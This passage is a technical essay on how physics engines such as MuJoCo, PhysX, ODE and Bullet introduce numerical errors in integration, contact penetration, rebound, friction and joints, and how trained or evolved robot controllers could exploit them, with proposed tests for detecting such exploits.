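In the copy of PhysX in Flax Engine's repository, a function that prepares bodies for the solver includes gyroscopic forces only on request. Without them, a free body keeps its energy but spins steadily about any axis, which violates the conservation of angular momentum. A controller that throws or catches objects could come to rely on them not wobbling.

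### How a controller reaches these regimes

The stability limits depend on the robot's inertia, which changes as it moves. Suppose a knee servo has a position gain of 100 N·m/rad and the engine computes its torque explicitly with a 5 ms step. While the foot is planted, the servo moves the trunk, which has an inertia of perhaps 0.5 kg·m², and ωh is 0.07. When the foot lifts, the servo moves only the lower leg. A 50 g leg that is 17 cm long has an inertia of about 0.0005 kg·m², which raises ωh to 2.2, beyond the limit. The simulation may therefore be stable in every standing test the designer runs but become unstable when a controller keeps the robot's feet in the air.

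A torque limit stops such a joint from diverging, but the joint still settles into a rapid oscillation of fixed size. A check for invalid or extremely large values won't catch this. If the foot touches the ground at the right moment in each cycle, the oscillation may carry the robot forward.

Light links caused a simulation failure for MiNI-Q, a 270 g four-legged robot whose lower links weigh about 1 g each. In *Around the World*, Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong (2026) simulated the robot in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that uses PhysX. The simulation failed outright with direct torque commands and a 2 ms step. They attribute the failure to the way the engine held each torque while it solved the contacts. They found it by replaying the same controller in other engines before trying it on the robot. They then trained with position commands, which leave the servo calculation to the engine.

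Many simulations also give joints too little inertia because they leave out the motor's rotor. The rotor spins much faster than the joint it drives, so it adds its own inertia multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. Isaac Gym sets this added inertia to zero by default. *SKooP* (2026), a study of learned walking, reports that controllers trained with this default failed in MuJoCo when the added inertia was also zero, but not when it was 0.005 kg·m². In the knee example, adding 0.005 kg·m² would lower ωh from 2.2 to 0.67. The failures are consistent with instability, but the study doesn't establish that instability caused them.

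Rapid torque reversals expose a different error. If a constant torque pushes a leg from rest for n steps, semi-implicit Euler moves the leg too far by a fraction 1/n. In the Isaac Lab experiments of *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), the controller issues 50 commands per second and most of the robots use a 5 ms physics step, so a command usually lasts four steps. The excess is then 25 percent, compared with 1 percent for a push that lasts half a second. An equal reverse torque cancels the extra distance if it stops the leg in midair, but not if the foot hits the ground first.

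### Evolved creatures that swam on numerical error

Karl Sims's evolved creatures are a clear example of a search process exploiting integration error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) reports that Sims's simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. When he selected creatures for swimming speed, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The integration errors accumulated and added energy to the simulation, which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

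The account doesn't identify the force responsible, but water drag is a plausible candidate. Drag depends on a part's surface area and inertia on its volume, so shrinking a part raises its ratio of damping to mass, and a high enough ratio makes an explicit update unstable. After Sims patched the exploit, the creatures evolved realistic ways of moving. The simulator he described in 1994 used a Runge–Kutta method that adjusts the time step according to its estimated error.

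In a later experiment, evolution could influence the time step. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of cells, in a simulator that used shorter steps for robots with more cells, on the assumption that these were less stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long step. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the engine pushed them out with a force that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum number of cells and changed the formula for the step. Because they made all three changes, their account doesn't show which was necessary.

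Both cases are anecdotes, with no published measurements of the energy gained. But the explanations are specific, and in both cases the researchers stopped the behavior by changing the simulator.

### How the time step changes a learned gait

A coarse time step can make walking harder to learn without creating an exploit that earns more reward. *GS-Playground* (2026), which introduces a new simulator, tests Isaac Lab on the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Training ran faster with one physics step per command than with four, but it reached a competitive reward only with four.

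In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) studied rewards meant to make a simulated humanoid walk smoothly. They retrained the humanoid in MuJoCo with a physics step of 1/60 s instead of the usual 3 ms, without changing the command rate. Over three training runs, joint acceleration was nearly five times higher. They attribute this to spikes in the contact forces that shorter steps average out.

The number doesn't measure how much the gait itself changed. Fu and colleagues calculated acceleration from differences between successive joint positions, so a coarser simulation could give a higher value for a similar gait. They also use the result to explain why their smoother gait didn't carry over from MuJoCo to Isaac Lab. But over three runs, the improvement in MuJoCo was only 7.2 percent against their main baseline and was not statistically significant, so there may have been little improvement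 to carry over.

Replaying the coarse-step controllers with a 3 ms step, without retraining, would show whether they learned a rougher gait or the integrator produced most of the joint acceleration. The gait would be responsible if the joints still accelerated as hard, and the integrator if the acceleration fell while the robot kept walking.

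## Penetration and false rebound in contact

Nick Cheney's evolved soft robots moved quickly because their lowest cells sank into the ground and the physics engine pushed them out again. Rigid bodies can gain speed in the same way. Simulated solids overlap all the time, usually by a fraction of a millimeter, and the engine has to separate them. Whether the separation adds energy depends on how the overlap arose and how the engine removes it.

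### How bodies come to overlap

Many engines create a contact only once two bodies overlap. A foot moving at speed v can then travel up to vh into the floor before any contact force acts on it, where h is the time step. With a 2 ms step, that is 2 mm at 1 m/s and 1 cm at 5 m/s. Le Lidec and colleagues point out that fixed-step methods cannot avoid such overlaps without moving the bodies back to the surface afterward, which adds computation because it requires more collision detection. The *Integration parameters* page in the manual for Rapier, an open-source engine, describes contacts that form earlier, while bodies are still slightly apart, so that the solver can stop them at the surface.

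Bodies in soft contact overlap by design. Overlap also builds up when the solver stops too early, as in the stack of two blocks described earlier. The ODE manual warns that its faster solver, which makes 20 passes by default, is inaccurate for some structures, including a robot standing on several legs. It recommends weaker motors and fewer contact points on the feet. Starting each training episode in a random pose can also place a foot inside the floor, with no work done to put it there.

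### MuJoCo's softness settings

MuJoCo computes the acceleration at a contact as a blend of two others. One is a₀, the acceleration that the bodies would have without the contact force. The other is that of a damped spring that returns the overlap to zero. Let d be the depth of the overlap and v the speed at which it grows. Then

a = (1 − z) a₀ − z (b v + k d)

where b and k are the spring's damping and stiffness per unit of mass. The weight z, called the impedance, lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the contact harder. Users set z through solimp. By default it rises from 0.9 at the surface to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. They set the spring through solref, which holds a time constant T (20 ms by default) and a damping ratio ζ (1 by default, which is critical damping). If z is constant, the formulas in the manual of MuJoCo reduce to zb = 2/T and zk = 1/(T²ζ²).

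For an object at rest, a and v are zero, which gives the resting depth:

d = a₀ (1 − z) T² ζ²

The depth is 0.39 mm when z = 0.9, a₀ equals gravity and the other settings are at their defaults. The true default depth is slightly smaller because z rises with depth.

The object's mass does not appear in this formula because gravity accelerates every object equally and MuJoCo makes the contact stiffer in proportion to the inertia it supports. In this example, a 1 kg object rests on the equivalent of a 25,000 N/m spring and a 10 kg object on one of 250,000 N/m, so both sink to the same depth. On a real rubber mat that behaved like a spring, the heavier object would sink ten times as deep. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* follows the same convention so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently. It also makes stability easier to predict, because the contact's natural frequency doesn't change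 with the mass.

The penetration depth changes if something presses on the object. An extra 90 N on a 1 kg block raises a₀ about tenfold, and the block sinks about 2 mm into the floor at the default settings.

### ODE's and Bullet's error-correction fraction

ODE and Bullet set a target for the speed at which the bodies should separate:

v⁺ = ERP · d/h − CFM · f

The error reduction parameter (ERP) is the fraction of the overlap that the engine is set to remove in one step. Constraint force mixing (CFM) lets the contact yield in proportion to the contact force. In ODE, ERP defaults to 0.2 and CFM to nearly zero, so contacts are hard unless the user softens them.

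These two numbers describe a spring and damper in disguise. For a stiffness k_p and a damping k_d, the manual of ODE gives

ERP = h k_p / (h k_p + k_d),  CFM = 1 / (h k_p + k_d)

A copy of Bullet's source code on Rust Digger contains the same formulas. In *Soft Constraints*, Catto (2011), who wrote the game engine Box2D, recounts at first taking the parameters for fudge factors and later learning that they had a mathematical basis.

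Solving the formulas for the stiffness gives k_p = ERP/(h · CFM), so halving the time step without changing ERP or CFM doubles the contact stiffness. Researchers who rerun a controller with a shorter step to test for exploits, as described earlier, therefore need to recompute both parameters first. Otherwise, the contact stiffness changes along with the numerical error. For a contact with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m and a damping of 500 N·s/m, ERP is 0.17 at a 2 ms step and 0.09 at 1 ms.

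The resting depth is f/k_p, so heavier objects sink deeper, as they do on a real mat. With fixed ERP and CFM, the depth also depends on the time step. ODE's manual advises against changing the time step during a simulation because the resting depth would change each time, and an object at rest would jitter and might gain energy.

### PhysX's speed limit and the energy in an overlap

PhysX aims to remove most of an overlap within one step. A setting called the maximum depenetration velocity, v_max, limits the speed that the correction can add. In simplified form, the target is

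v⁺ = min(d/h, v_max)

The limit matters because d/h can be large. Suppose a body lies at rest 1 cm inside the floor and the step is 2 ms. To remove the whole overlap in one step, the engine has to give the body a speed of 5 m/s, which the body keeps after it leaves the floor. Its kinetic energy is then 12.5 J per kilogram, enough to raise it about 1.3 m. With a limit of 1 m/s, the energy is 0.5 J per kilogram.

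| Rule for the 1 cm overlap | Highest speed | Energy per kg | Rise from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal in one 2 ms step | 5 m/s | 12.5 J | 1.3 m |
| Full removal, limited to 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.5 J | 5 cm |
| ERP of 0.2, no softness | 1 m/s | 0.5 J | 5 cm |
| MuJoCo's default settings | 0.18 m/s | 0.02 J | 1 cm, to the surface |

With an ERP of 0.2, the body moves out gradually, by a fifth of the remaining depth per step, only if a load holds it down. A free body reaches 1 m/s in the first step and then coasts, because the contact cannot pull it back. With an overlap of 5 cm, the same ERP would give 5 m/s, but the limit would still hold the speed to 1 m/s. ODE also offers such a limit, to stop deeply embedded objects from popping out, but sets it to infinity by default.

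If the simulator removes a given overlap in a single step, halving the step length doubles the exit speed and quadruples the kinetic energy. Overlaps caused by a fast approach are an exception, because they shrink with the step. A foot that arrives at speed v sinks at most vh in a step of length h, so removing the whole overlap in one step sends it back at no more than v. This rebound is false, but it cannot by itself give the foot more energy than it had on arrival.

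Engines can also separate bodies without giving them speed through post-stabilization, which shifts their positions in a separate calculation after the main update. Lifting a body by 1 cm this way adds only the potential energy of the new height, about 0.1 J per kilogram. According to de Jong's 2014 master's thesis, *Rigid-Body Simulation with Gaming Engines*, this method requires solving a second system of equations at each step and can perform poorly when the overlap is large.

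### How a controller could harvest the push

A controller can repeatedly gain energy from overlaps only if creating them takes less work than the engine returns. An accurately simulated spring returns only as much energy as it took to compress. Error correction, by contrast, releases an amount of energy that depends on the overlap's depth, the time step and the mass, regardless of the work that produced the overlap.

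Suppose the solver stops too early, so the floor resists less than it should, and a controller pushes a foot 2 mm into it against an average force of 100 N. This takes 0.2 J. The controller then relaxes some joints, which makes the contact equations easier to solve, and the engine removes the overlap in one 2 ms step. If the foot and the parts that move with it have an effective mass of 5 kg, they leave at 1 m/s with 2.5 J of kinetic energy. The cycle gains 2.3 J, or 11.5 W at five cycles per second. With an ERP of 0.2, the engine would remove only 20% of the overlap in that step, so the foot would leave at 0.2 m/s with 0.1 J, and the controller would lose energy each cycle.

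The robot gains more energy if its leg is straight and stiff, because the engine then has to move the whole robot to free the foot. If the leg is loose, the engine moves little more than the foot. For the 1 cm overlap above, a 12 kg robot would receive 150 J through a stiff leg, but only about 6 J through a loose leg with a 0.5 kg foot. Training could therefore favor a controller that stiffens its leg just before the push.

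Fingers can create overlaps more easily than feet. On flat ground, a robot can press down harder than its own weight only briefly, while its body accelerates upward. Two fingers squeezing an object brace each other, so each can press with the full strength of its motors indefinitely. If one finger then opens, the overlap at the other pushes the object away. A reward for throwing distance would favor a hand that squeezes hard and releases one side first.

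### How engines set rebound

Real objects also bounce, so not every rebound is an artifact. Many engines let the user set the coefficient of restitution e, which is the ratio of rebound speed to impact speed, and then apply Newton's impact law, v⁺ = −e v⁻, along the contact normal. With e = 0 the object does not rebound, and with e = 1 it loses no energy in the impact.

MuJoCo has no such coefficient. The rebound follows from the damping of the contact. At the default damping ratio of 1, an object that lands at 1 m/s doesn't bounce. A lower ratio makes the contact springy. If gravity is negligible during the impact and the time step is short, the restitution is

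e = exp(−2φ / tan φ), where cos φ = ζ

A damping ratio of 0.2 gives e = 0.57, so the object keeps about a third of its energy. For perfectly elastic collisions, MuJoCo's manual describes a second format for solref, in which the user specifies stiffness and damping directly and sets the damping to zero. Newton, a newer engine that can run MuJoCo's solver, may not apply that setting. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* states that if a material's stiffness or damping is zero or negative, the engine uses MuJoCo's default contact settings instead, so a ball given zero damping to make it bounce would hardly bounce.

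### Rebound with more energy than the impact

A springy contact can return more energy than it receives if the time step is too long. MuJoCo guards against this by keeping the time constant T at no less than two time steps, unless the user turns the check off. But the stiffness also depends on the damping ratio ζ. Since zk = 1/(T²ζ²), lowering ζ from 1 to 0.2 makes the contact 25 times as stiff.

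The check allows a 2 ms step with T = 4 ms and ζ = 0.2. If a foot arrives at 1 m/s and is 1 mm deep when the contact first acts, the damping removes exactly the incoming 1 m/s in one step, and the spring adds h · d/(T²ζ²), which is 3.1 m/s outward. The foot leaves with nearly ten times the energy it brought. This problem does not occur at the default T of 20 ms with the same damping ratio and step.

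Restitution and error correction can also add up. Both work by setting a target for the separating speed, and if the engine sums the two targets, then

v⁺ = e v + ERP · d/h

for a body that arrives at speed v. The depth d lies between zero and vh, depending on when in the step the body reached the surface. With e = 1 and an ERP of 0.2, the rebound speed is therefore between 1.0 and 1.2 times the impact speed. If every depth in this range is equally likely, each bounce adds 21 percent to the energy on average.

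Shortening the time step does not change this result, because it reduces the depth and raises the correction per millimeter by the same factor. De Jong saw this in the version of Bullet that came with a 2013 version of the animation program Blender. A ball with a restitution of 1, dropped on a fixed surface, should keep returning to the same height, but it gained energy by amounts that looked random. Reducing the step from 100 ms to 1 ms did not fix this. De Jong compared the ball's path with simulations of known correction methods and concluded that Bullet changed the velocity for small overlaps and the position for large ones. Because the test is old, the result may not apply to current versions of Bullet. An engine can avoid the problem by using the larger of the two targets instead of their sum.

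For less bouncy materials, the added speed restores some of the energy that the impact should remove. A body with e = 0.5 should keep 25 percent of its energy. The correction can raise this to as much as 49 percent. This is harder to notice than a ball that bounces higher each time, but hopping would still take less energy for a simulated robot than for a real one.

### Friction combined with restitution

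Even without overlap, Newton's impact law can create energy when combined with friction. The law fixes the rebound speed along the normal, whatever friction does. If a body lands off-center, the impact makes it spin, and the spin can reverse the contact point's sliding direction. Friction then pushes the body in the direction of its original motion.

A 1 kg rod, 2 m long, falls at 1 m/s and drifts to the right at 0.5 m/s without spinning, so its kinetic energy is 0.625 J. It leans 45° to the right, with its lower end on the left. That end hits the floor with a coefficient of restitution e = 1 and a friction coefficient of 0.5. To reverse the end's vertical velocity and stop it from sliding, the floor has to deliver an upward impulse of 1.06 N·s and a rightward impulse of 0.44 N·s. Their ratio is 0.41, which is below the friction coefficient, so the impulses satisfy Coulomb's law. But the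 rod leaves with 0.734 J, a gain of 17 percent. With e = 0.9 it still gains 8 percent.

Legs and fingers usually hit surfaces at an angle, so a robot could reach such states often. However, the energy gain requires a high coefficient of restitution e, and many training setups set e to zero. That removes this problem, but not the energy that error correction adds.

### Evidence from learned behavior

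Cheney's robots are still the clearest case of a search process exploiting penetration, but they were soft and evolved, not rigid with trained controllers.

The evidence that the controller exploited penetration is weaker for the Open Ant, whose jittering feet stopped moving it after changes to solref and solimp. Those settings also affect friction, which depends on the normal force at a contact, so the result doesn't show that the feet gained their speed from penetration. There appears to be no published case in which researchers traced a trained controller's advantage to false restitution. De Jong's experiment shows that a widely used engine could create energy in a bounce, but it involved a passive ball.

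Few researchers may have measured how deep a learned controller pushes a robot hand into an object during simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 learning-based methods for robot hands, 54 of which train by trial and error in GPU simulators. Where these papers report penetration depth, they measure it in a reference, such as a planned grasp, before the controller runs, and not in the physics that produced the motion. For example, BimanGrasp, a method for two-handed grasping, rejects computed grasps whose overlaps total more than 1.5 mm. That check would not catch a controller that presses deeper during the motion.

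A more direct test is to add up the work the floor does on the robot. A fixed floor can only absorb energy or return what it stored while the foot was pressing in. For each contact and step, the work is the contact force times the time step h times the contact point's velocity along the force, using the average of the velocities before and after the step. If the total over a long episode is positive, the contacts are adding energy to the robot. Comparing that total with the work of the motors would show how much the gait depends on this energy.

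### When softness is more accurate

An overlap can represent the compression of a real sole or fingertip, so it is not always an error. Abuelsamen notes that the depth depends on the chosen softness and is not a property of the engine. If a real sole compresses by 2 mm under a given load, a simulated foot that sinks 2 mm under the same load is accurate, and a contact that allowed no overlap would be less accurate.

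A 1 kg foot that lands at 1 m/s on a sole with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m compresses it by about 4.5 mm over 7 ms, and the force peaks at about 220 N. Once the simulator's time step is short enough to resolve those 7 ms, shortening it further barely changes the peak. In a hard contact, the peak depends on the time step, as in the earlier example of a landing foot. A controller trained on the calibrated sole therefore has a better chance of learning how hard it can land.

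Calibration has to include damping, because how the sole rebounds matters as much as how far it compresses. MuJoCo's manual recommends the format that specifies stiffness and damping directly for fitting a contact to measurements. If the simulated sole matches accurate measurements, a controller that bounces on it is using real physics, as a runner does in springy shoes.

Even a well-fitted soft contact model leaves out how slowly some materials recover. If a finger presses into foam, pulls back quickly and presses again, the foam is still dented at the second press. MuJoCo does not track the dent and, according to its manual, assumes that every object regains its shape before the next contact. A simulated foot that taps the floor 30 times a second therefore gets the full force of an undeformed sole each time, while a real foam sole might still be flat from the previous tap.

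## Friction approximations and false grip

False rebound comes from the normal force, which pushes bodies apart at a contact. Legs and fingers also depend on friction, the sideways force that stops a foot from sliding backward and an object from falling out of a hand. Friction pyramids, convex relaxation and soft contact each distort friction differently. Many engines combine two of these approximations, and stopping the solver early adds another error.

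### Pyramids in place of cones

Under Coulomb's law, friction can reach μfₙ in any direction, so the allowed sideways forces fill a disk. Many engines replace the disk with a square, because straight edges give linear equations, which are easier to solve. The engine picks two perpendicular axes in the contact plane and splits the friction force into components f₁ and f₂ along them. It then applies one of two limits:

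Box bound: |f₁| ≤ μfₙ and |f₂| ≤ μfₙ
Inscribed pyramid: |f₁| + |f₂| ≤ μfₙ

The box bound and the inscribed pyramid both give the correct friction limit along the axes. On the diagonal, the box bound lets both components reach their limit at once, so total friction can reach √2 μfₙ, 41 percent too much. Beker and colleagues point out that Bullet's usual solver and ODE's faster one both limit the components separately. The inscribed pyramid allows only μfₙ/√2 on the diagonal, 29 percent too little. MuJoCo's pyramid is inscribed, because all the forces it allows lie inside the true cone.

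With μ = 0.5, the steepest slope on which a block can rest depends on how the slope runs relative to the two axes:

| Friction limit | Slope along an axis | Slope along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| True cone | 26.6° | 26.6° |
| Box bound | 26.6° | 35.3° |
| Inscribed pyramid | 26.6° | 19.5° |

The square also turns the friction force away from the direction of sliding. Friction removes as much energy as its limit allows, and on a square the force that does this is nearly always at a corner. If a block slides at 10° to the first axis, the box bound gives a friction force at 45° to the axis, which removes the small sideways velocity first and bends the path toward the axis. Under the inscribed pyramid, friction acts only along the first axis and doesn't reduce the sideways velocity, so the path bends away from the axis. Le Lidec and colleagues launched a simulated cube in a straight line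 across a plane and saw the linearized friction push it off course.

A controller could gain traction from the box bound by choosing its heading. With μ = 0.5, a robot can accelerate at 4.9 m/s² along an axis and 6.9 m/s² along the diagonal, so a reward for fast starts or tight turns would favor pushing off diagonally. The controller can learn this only if the axes stay fixed in the world and it can tell which way it faces, or if every episode starts with the same heading. If the engine aligns one axis with the current slip direction, the friction limit is correct for a sliding contact.

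Rotating the whole scene by 45° and replaying the controller is an easy test for this exploit, provided the engine's friction axes don't rotate with the scene. On real flat ground, speed doesn't depend on heading, so a consistent change in speed would suggest that the controller is exploiting the friction pyramid.

Adding edges to the friction pyramid reduces the error but requires more computation. An inscribed pyramid with n edges underestimates the friction limit by at most 1 − cos(π/n), which is 7.6 percent for eight edges and 1.9 percent for sixteen. Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution* describes the direction dependence of its pyramid as slight. That may be true for a robot that rarely slips, but a robot that accelerates at the limit of its grip would be subject to the full error.

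### Sliding contacts that lift off

Convex relaxation can keep the round cone, but it changes what happens along the normal when a contact slides. Let d be the gap at the start of the step, h the time step, vₙ⁺ the final separating speed and vₜ⁺ the final sliding velocity. For a hard contact that carries force, the exact law and the relaxed law are

Exact: d/h + vₙ⁺ = 0
Relaxed: d/h + vₙ⁺ = μ‖vₜ⁺‖

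The exact law closes the gap by the end of the step. The relaxed law makes a sliding contact open in proportion to its sliding speed. During steady sliding, vₙ⁺ is zero, so the body glides at a height of

d = hμ‖vₜ‖

With a 2 ms step, μ = 1 and a sliding speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 2 mm. The floor still supports the body and slows it by friction across this gap. The relaxation doesn't affect a sticking contact, because its sliding speed is zero.

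The gap shrinks with the time step, but a sudden slip also produces an upward velocity that doesn't shrink. Suppose a foot that behaves like a free mass is touching the floor and would slide at speed s under the exact law. The relaxed law gives it a sliding speed of s/(1 + μ²) and an upward speed of μs/(1 + μ²). With μ = 0.5 and s = 1 m/s, the foot slides at 0.8 m/s and rises at 0.4 m/s, which carries it 8 mm off the floor.

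Both effects appear in tests by Le Lidec and colleagues. A cube that started with a sideways velocity bounced as it slid, and its energy deviated from the analytical solution. When they dragged a cube with a slowly growing force, it slid at a height proportional to the time step. They write that roboticists still debate whether the effect is serious enough to rule out the relaxation.

The kick turns sliding into upward motion, which flat ground cannot do to such a foot, but it adds no energy. The relaxed solver picks the allowed velocity closest to the free velocity, and standing still is always allowed, so the result cannot have more kinetic energy than the free motion. A controller that skids its feet as they land could use the kick to clear the floor without lifting its legs. Skidding wouldn't reduce friction much overall, because the floor still has to carry the robot's weight on average.

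In one formulation used by Drake, an open-source robotics engine, the gap remains even with very short steps. Abuelsamen quotes the developers as saying that the effect "unfortunately does not go away" as the step shrinks. The damping of the soft contact explains this. In simplified form, a contact of stiffness k pushes back with

fₙ = −k [d + (h + τ) vₙ⁺]

where τ is the damping divided by the stiffness. The relaxation replaces vₙ⁺ with vₙ⁺ − μ‖vₜ⁺‖, so the damper responds to sliding as if the bodies were approaching each other. At a steady height, this gives

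d = −fₙ/k + (h + τ) μ‖vₜ‖

The first term is the compression under load, and the second is the lift. As h approaches zero, the lift approaches τμ‖vₜ‖. For the sole described earlier, with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m and a damping of 500 N·s/m, τ is 10 ms. At 1 m/s and μ = 1, the lift is 12 mm with a 2 ms step and falls only to 10 mm as the step approaches zero. If an engine creates contacts only when bodies overlap, the body cannot settle above the surface, so it sinks less deeply while sliding or repeatedly loses contact.

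In MuJoCo's relaxed model, a slip can start only with some motion along the normal, as the developers acknowledge. They call the effect numerically small and argue that it adds realism, because an object resting in a soft surface should rise a little when pushed sideways. A real object may do so, but the realism is partly a coincidence, because the rise in the model depends on the friction coefficient, sliding speed and damping, while the real rise depends on the shape and material of the surfaces.

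RaiSim, a closed-source engine for legged robots, avoids the lift by forcing the separating speed of a sliding contact to zero, but it no longer requires friction to oppose the slip exactly. Le Lidec and colleagues reimplemented its method and found that the sliding cube followed the correct energy curve more closely than under the relaxation, but lost energy too slowly. A controller could exploit that too, since sliding would dissipate less energy than it should.

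### Grips that creep

Softening the contact (regularization) removes static friction. A soft contact has a spring along the normal, so a steady load produces a fixed penetration depth. MuJoCo's contact has only a damper sideways, because the engine doesn't record where the surfaces first touched and so has no displacement to correct. A damper exerts force only while it moves, so any steady sideways load makes the contact slide, even a load far below the Coulomb limit.

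In an example from Beker and colleagues, a simulated pen held between two fingers slips downward however hard the fingers press. Pressing harder raises the maximum friction the contact can supply, but the friction on the pen is already below that maximum, and a real pen would stay in place.

The speed of the creep follows from the softness settings described earlier. If a contact carries a steady sideways force f and the body has an effective mass m at that point, then

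v = (1 − z) T f / (2rm)

where z is the impedance, T is the time constant and r is a setting called impratio, which is 1 by default. If two heavy fingers hold a pen, each carries half of its weight. With z = 0.9 and T = 20 ms, the pen creeps at about 5 mm/s, or 5 cm in ten seconds. Its weight doesn't matter, because f and m grow together. A harder squeeze deepens the contact and can raise z to 0.95, which halves the creep but doesn't stop it.

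A robot's feet can also creep when it is standing. On a 10° slope, each foot of a 12 kg four-legged robot carries a sideways load of about 5 N. If the effective mass at each foot is 1 kg, the robot drifts downhill at about 5 mm/s, or 30 cm per minute. Le Lidec and colleagues saw a related effect when they pushed sideways on a standing Solo-12, a small four-legged robot. Its feet oscillated when the contacts were soft in the sideways direction.

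Creep usually makes a task harder, but a controller could use it to move an object within its grip. To lower a pen between its fingers, a real hand has to loosen its hold or roll the pen. In simulation, a controller could keep a firm grip and wait for gravity to pull the pen down, with no risk of dropping it, but on a real hand the same grip would hold the pen in place.

### MuJoCo's friction settings

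MuJoCo offers a pyramidal friction cone, the default, and an elliptic one. The elliptic cone is round when the friction coefficients along both axes are equal, so friction does not depend on heading. The pyramidal cone gives a simpler problem that is often faster to solve. Neither cone restores static friction, because contact is soft with both.

The impratio setting makes the contact stiffer against sliding than against penetration. Raising it from 1 to 10 divides the creep speed by ten, so the pen in the example would slip at 0.5 mm/s. The friction coefficient stays the same, so the pen still falls if its weight exceeds the Coulomb limit. High values can make the equations harder to solve. They also work better with the elliptic cone than with the pyramidal one, because each edge of the pyramid combines a normal force with a sideways force, and the engine cannot stiffen one without affecting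 the other.

The no-slip pass, which is off by default, runs after the main solver. It holds the normal forces fixed and recomputes the friction forces without their softness, for a number of iterations set by the user. This can suppress the remaining creep, but because the normal forces don't adjust to the new friction forces, the two sets of forces no longer solve a single well-defined problem. The pass is also missing from MuJoCo Warp, the engine's version for NVIDIA GPUs, as Abuelsamen notes.

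*Making the grasp honest* (2026), a set of notes on simulating a low-cost robot arm, summarizes MuJoCo's advice for preventing slip as an elliptic friction cone, an impratio of about 10 and the Newton solver. The notes also describe a different grip failure, in which a toy boat turned 6.9° between the gripper's jaws. An ordinary point contact resists sliding but not twisting, so MuJoCo has a separate coefficient for twisting friction. The boat's coefficient was suitable, but MuJoCo used the gripper's, which was a tenth as large, because the gripper had a higher priority setting. This is MuJoCo's documented behavior, so the fix was to change the model, not the solver.

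According to the same notes, MuJoCo added an adhesion setting in July 2026, described in its documentation as a physical stabilizer for grasping. Adhesion pulls surfaces together, which gives a grip that friction alone would not. This helps keep an object still while testing something else, but a controller trained with it could learn to squeeze too lightly and then drop the object when run on a real robot.

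### Friction from an unfinished solve

The Coulomb limit depends on the normal force, so an error in that force also makes the grip wrong. In the earlier example of a 10 kg block on a 0.1 kg block, ten solver passes left the floor's normal force at 9.4 N instead of 99 N. With μ = 0.5, the floor could supply only 4.7 N of friction instead of 49 N, and a light push would move a stack that should stay still.

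Simulated friction can also be too high. Solvers often start from the previous step's forces, which are too large when a load has just dropped. Suppose a finger relaxes its grip from 50 N to 10 N, but the solver stops before converging, at a normal force of 30 N. With μ = 0.5, the finger could resist a sideways force of 15 N for that step instead of 5 N. A controller that repeatedly squeezes and relaxes might then hold an object with less average effort than a real grip would need.

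Grasping is more prone to these errors than walking. A grasp, as Abuelsamen explains, involves many lasting contacts that are close to slipping and an object much lighter than the hand, both of which make the contact forces harder to solve for. A walking robot has fewer contacts, and the ground doesn't move. In tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, the choice of contact model made little difference to a quadruped's speed on flat ground with good grip.

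### Evidence from robots and grasps

The experiments with the sliding cubes and the standing Solo-12 show that the errors occur, but no controller in them had learned to exploit the errors. The diagonal sprints, skidding hops and pulsed grips described above are predictions from the formulas.

The Open Ant's jittering feet are the closest example to a learned controller exploiting creep, because the contact settings that stopped the robot from sliding also affect creep. But at MuJoCo's default values, a sideways push of 1 N on a foot with an effective mass of 0.1 kg makes it creep at only 1 cm/s, and pushes in opposite directions mostly cancel. Creep alone therefore probably didn't move the robot at a useful speed, although the jitter may have combined creep with slipping or rebound.

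Training often produces rapid foot motion even when no simulator artifact rewards it. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) describes how random commands make lighter robots stutter early in training. The stutter turns into rapid footsteps, which help the robot learn to stand and walk. The paper doesn't attribute this to a friction error, and the behavior may be harmless. But the controller tries many short, light contacts early in training, and it could come across an error in how the simulator models their grip.

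Morgenstein and colleagues also question whether training needs accurate friction. They first trained a controller for Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo in Isaac Lab, without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then trained a second controller to imitate the resulting motion in a MuJoCo model fitted to the real robot, and this controller worked on the hardware without further training. They argue that an accurate model can make learning harder, citing 2025 work on static friction by Hu and colleagues. Their result concerns friction inside the joints and still relied on an accurate model in the second stage, so it doesn't show that errors in foot friction are harmless.

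A friction coefficient measured on a real surface doesn't guarantee the right grip in a simulator. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, measured a coefficient of 0.18 between a cube and a table, but the values that best reproduced recorded tosses were 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. They also fitted stiffness and damping, so the friction values may have compensated for other errors. The same coefficient could therefore produce different grip when a controller is moved to another engine.

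The evidence on how much this matters for grasping is mixed. *Making the grasp honest* cites IPC-GraspSim, a simulator that models soft, non-overlapping jaw contacts and predicted the outcomes of 2,000 physical grasps better than Isaac Gym. The notes also cite SIMPLER, a project that checks whether simulation ranks robot controllers in the same order as real tests. Varying the objects' friction by a factor of 16 barely changed how well the rankings matched, whereas poorly fitted motor gains made the match about three times worse. However, a ranking can be correct even when every controller's success rate is wrong, and SIMPLER's tasks did not test whether an object twists in the hand.

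## Joint limits, drifting joints and unphysical force

Engines often enforce joints, joint limits and motors with the same approximate solver they use for contacts. Errors in these constraints act inside the robot, so they can move it even when it touches nothing.

### How joints come apart

In maximal coordinates, a hinge is a constraint that keeps a point on one link at the same place as a point on the next. The solver works with velocities, so it only matches the two points' velocities. Because the engine holds each velocity fixed for a whole step instead of changing it continuously, the points can still drift apart.

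Suppose a leg turns at 10 rad/s about a fixed hip, with its center of mass L = 0.3 m from the hinge. In a 5 ms step, the engine turns the leg by 0.05 rad but moves its center of mass along a straight line instead of an arc. The top of the leg leaves the hinge by about ½Lω²h², or 0.4 mm, even with no solver error. The leg drifts outward whichever way it turns, so swinging it back and forth keeps widening the gap. If nothing corrects the drift, the gap reaches about 7 cm in one second.

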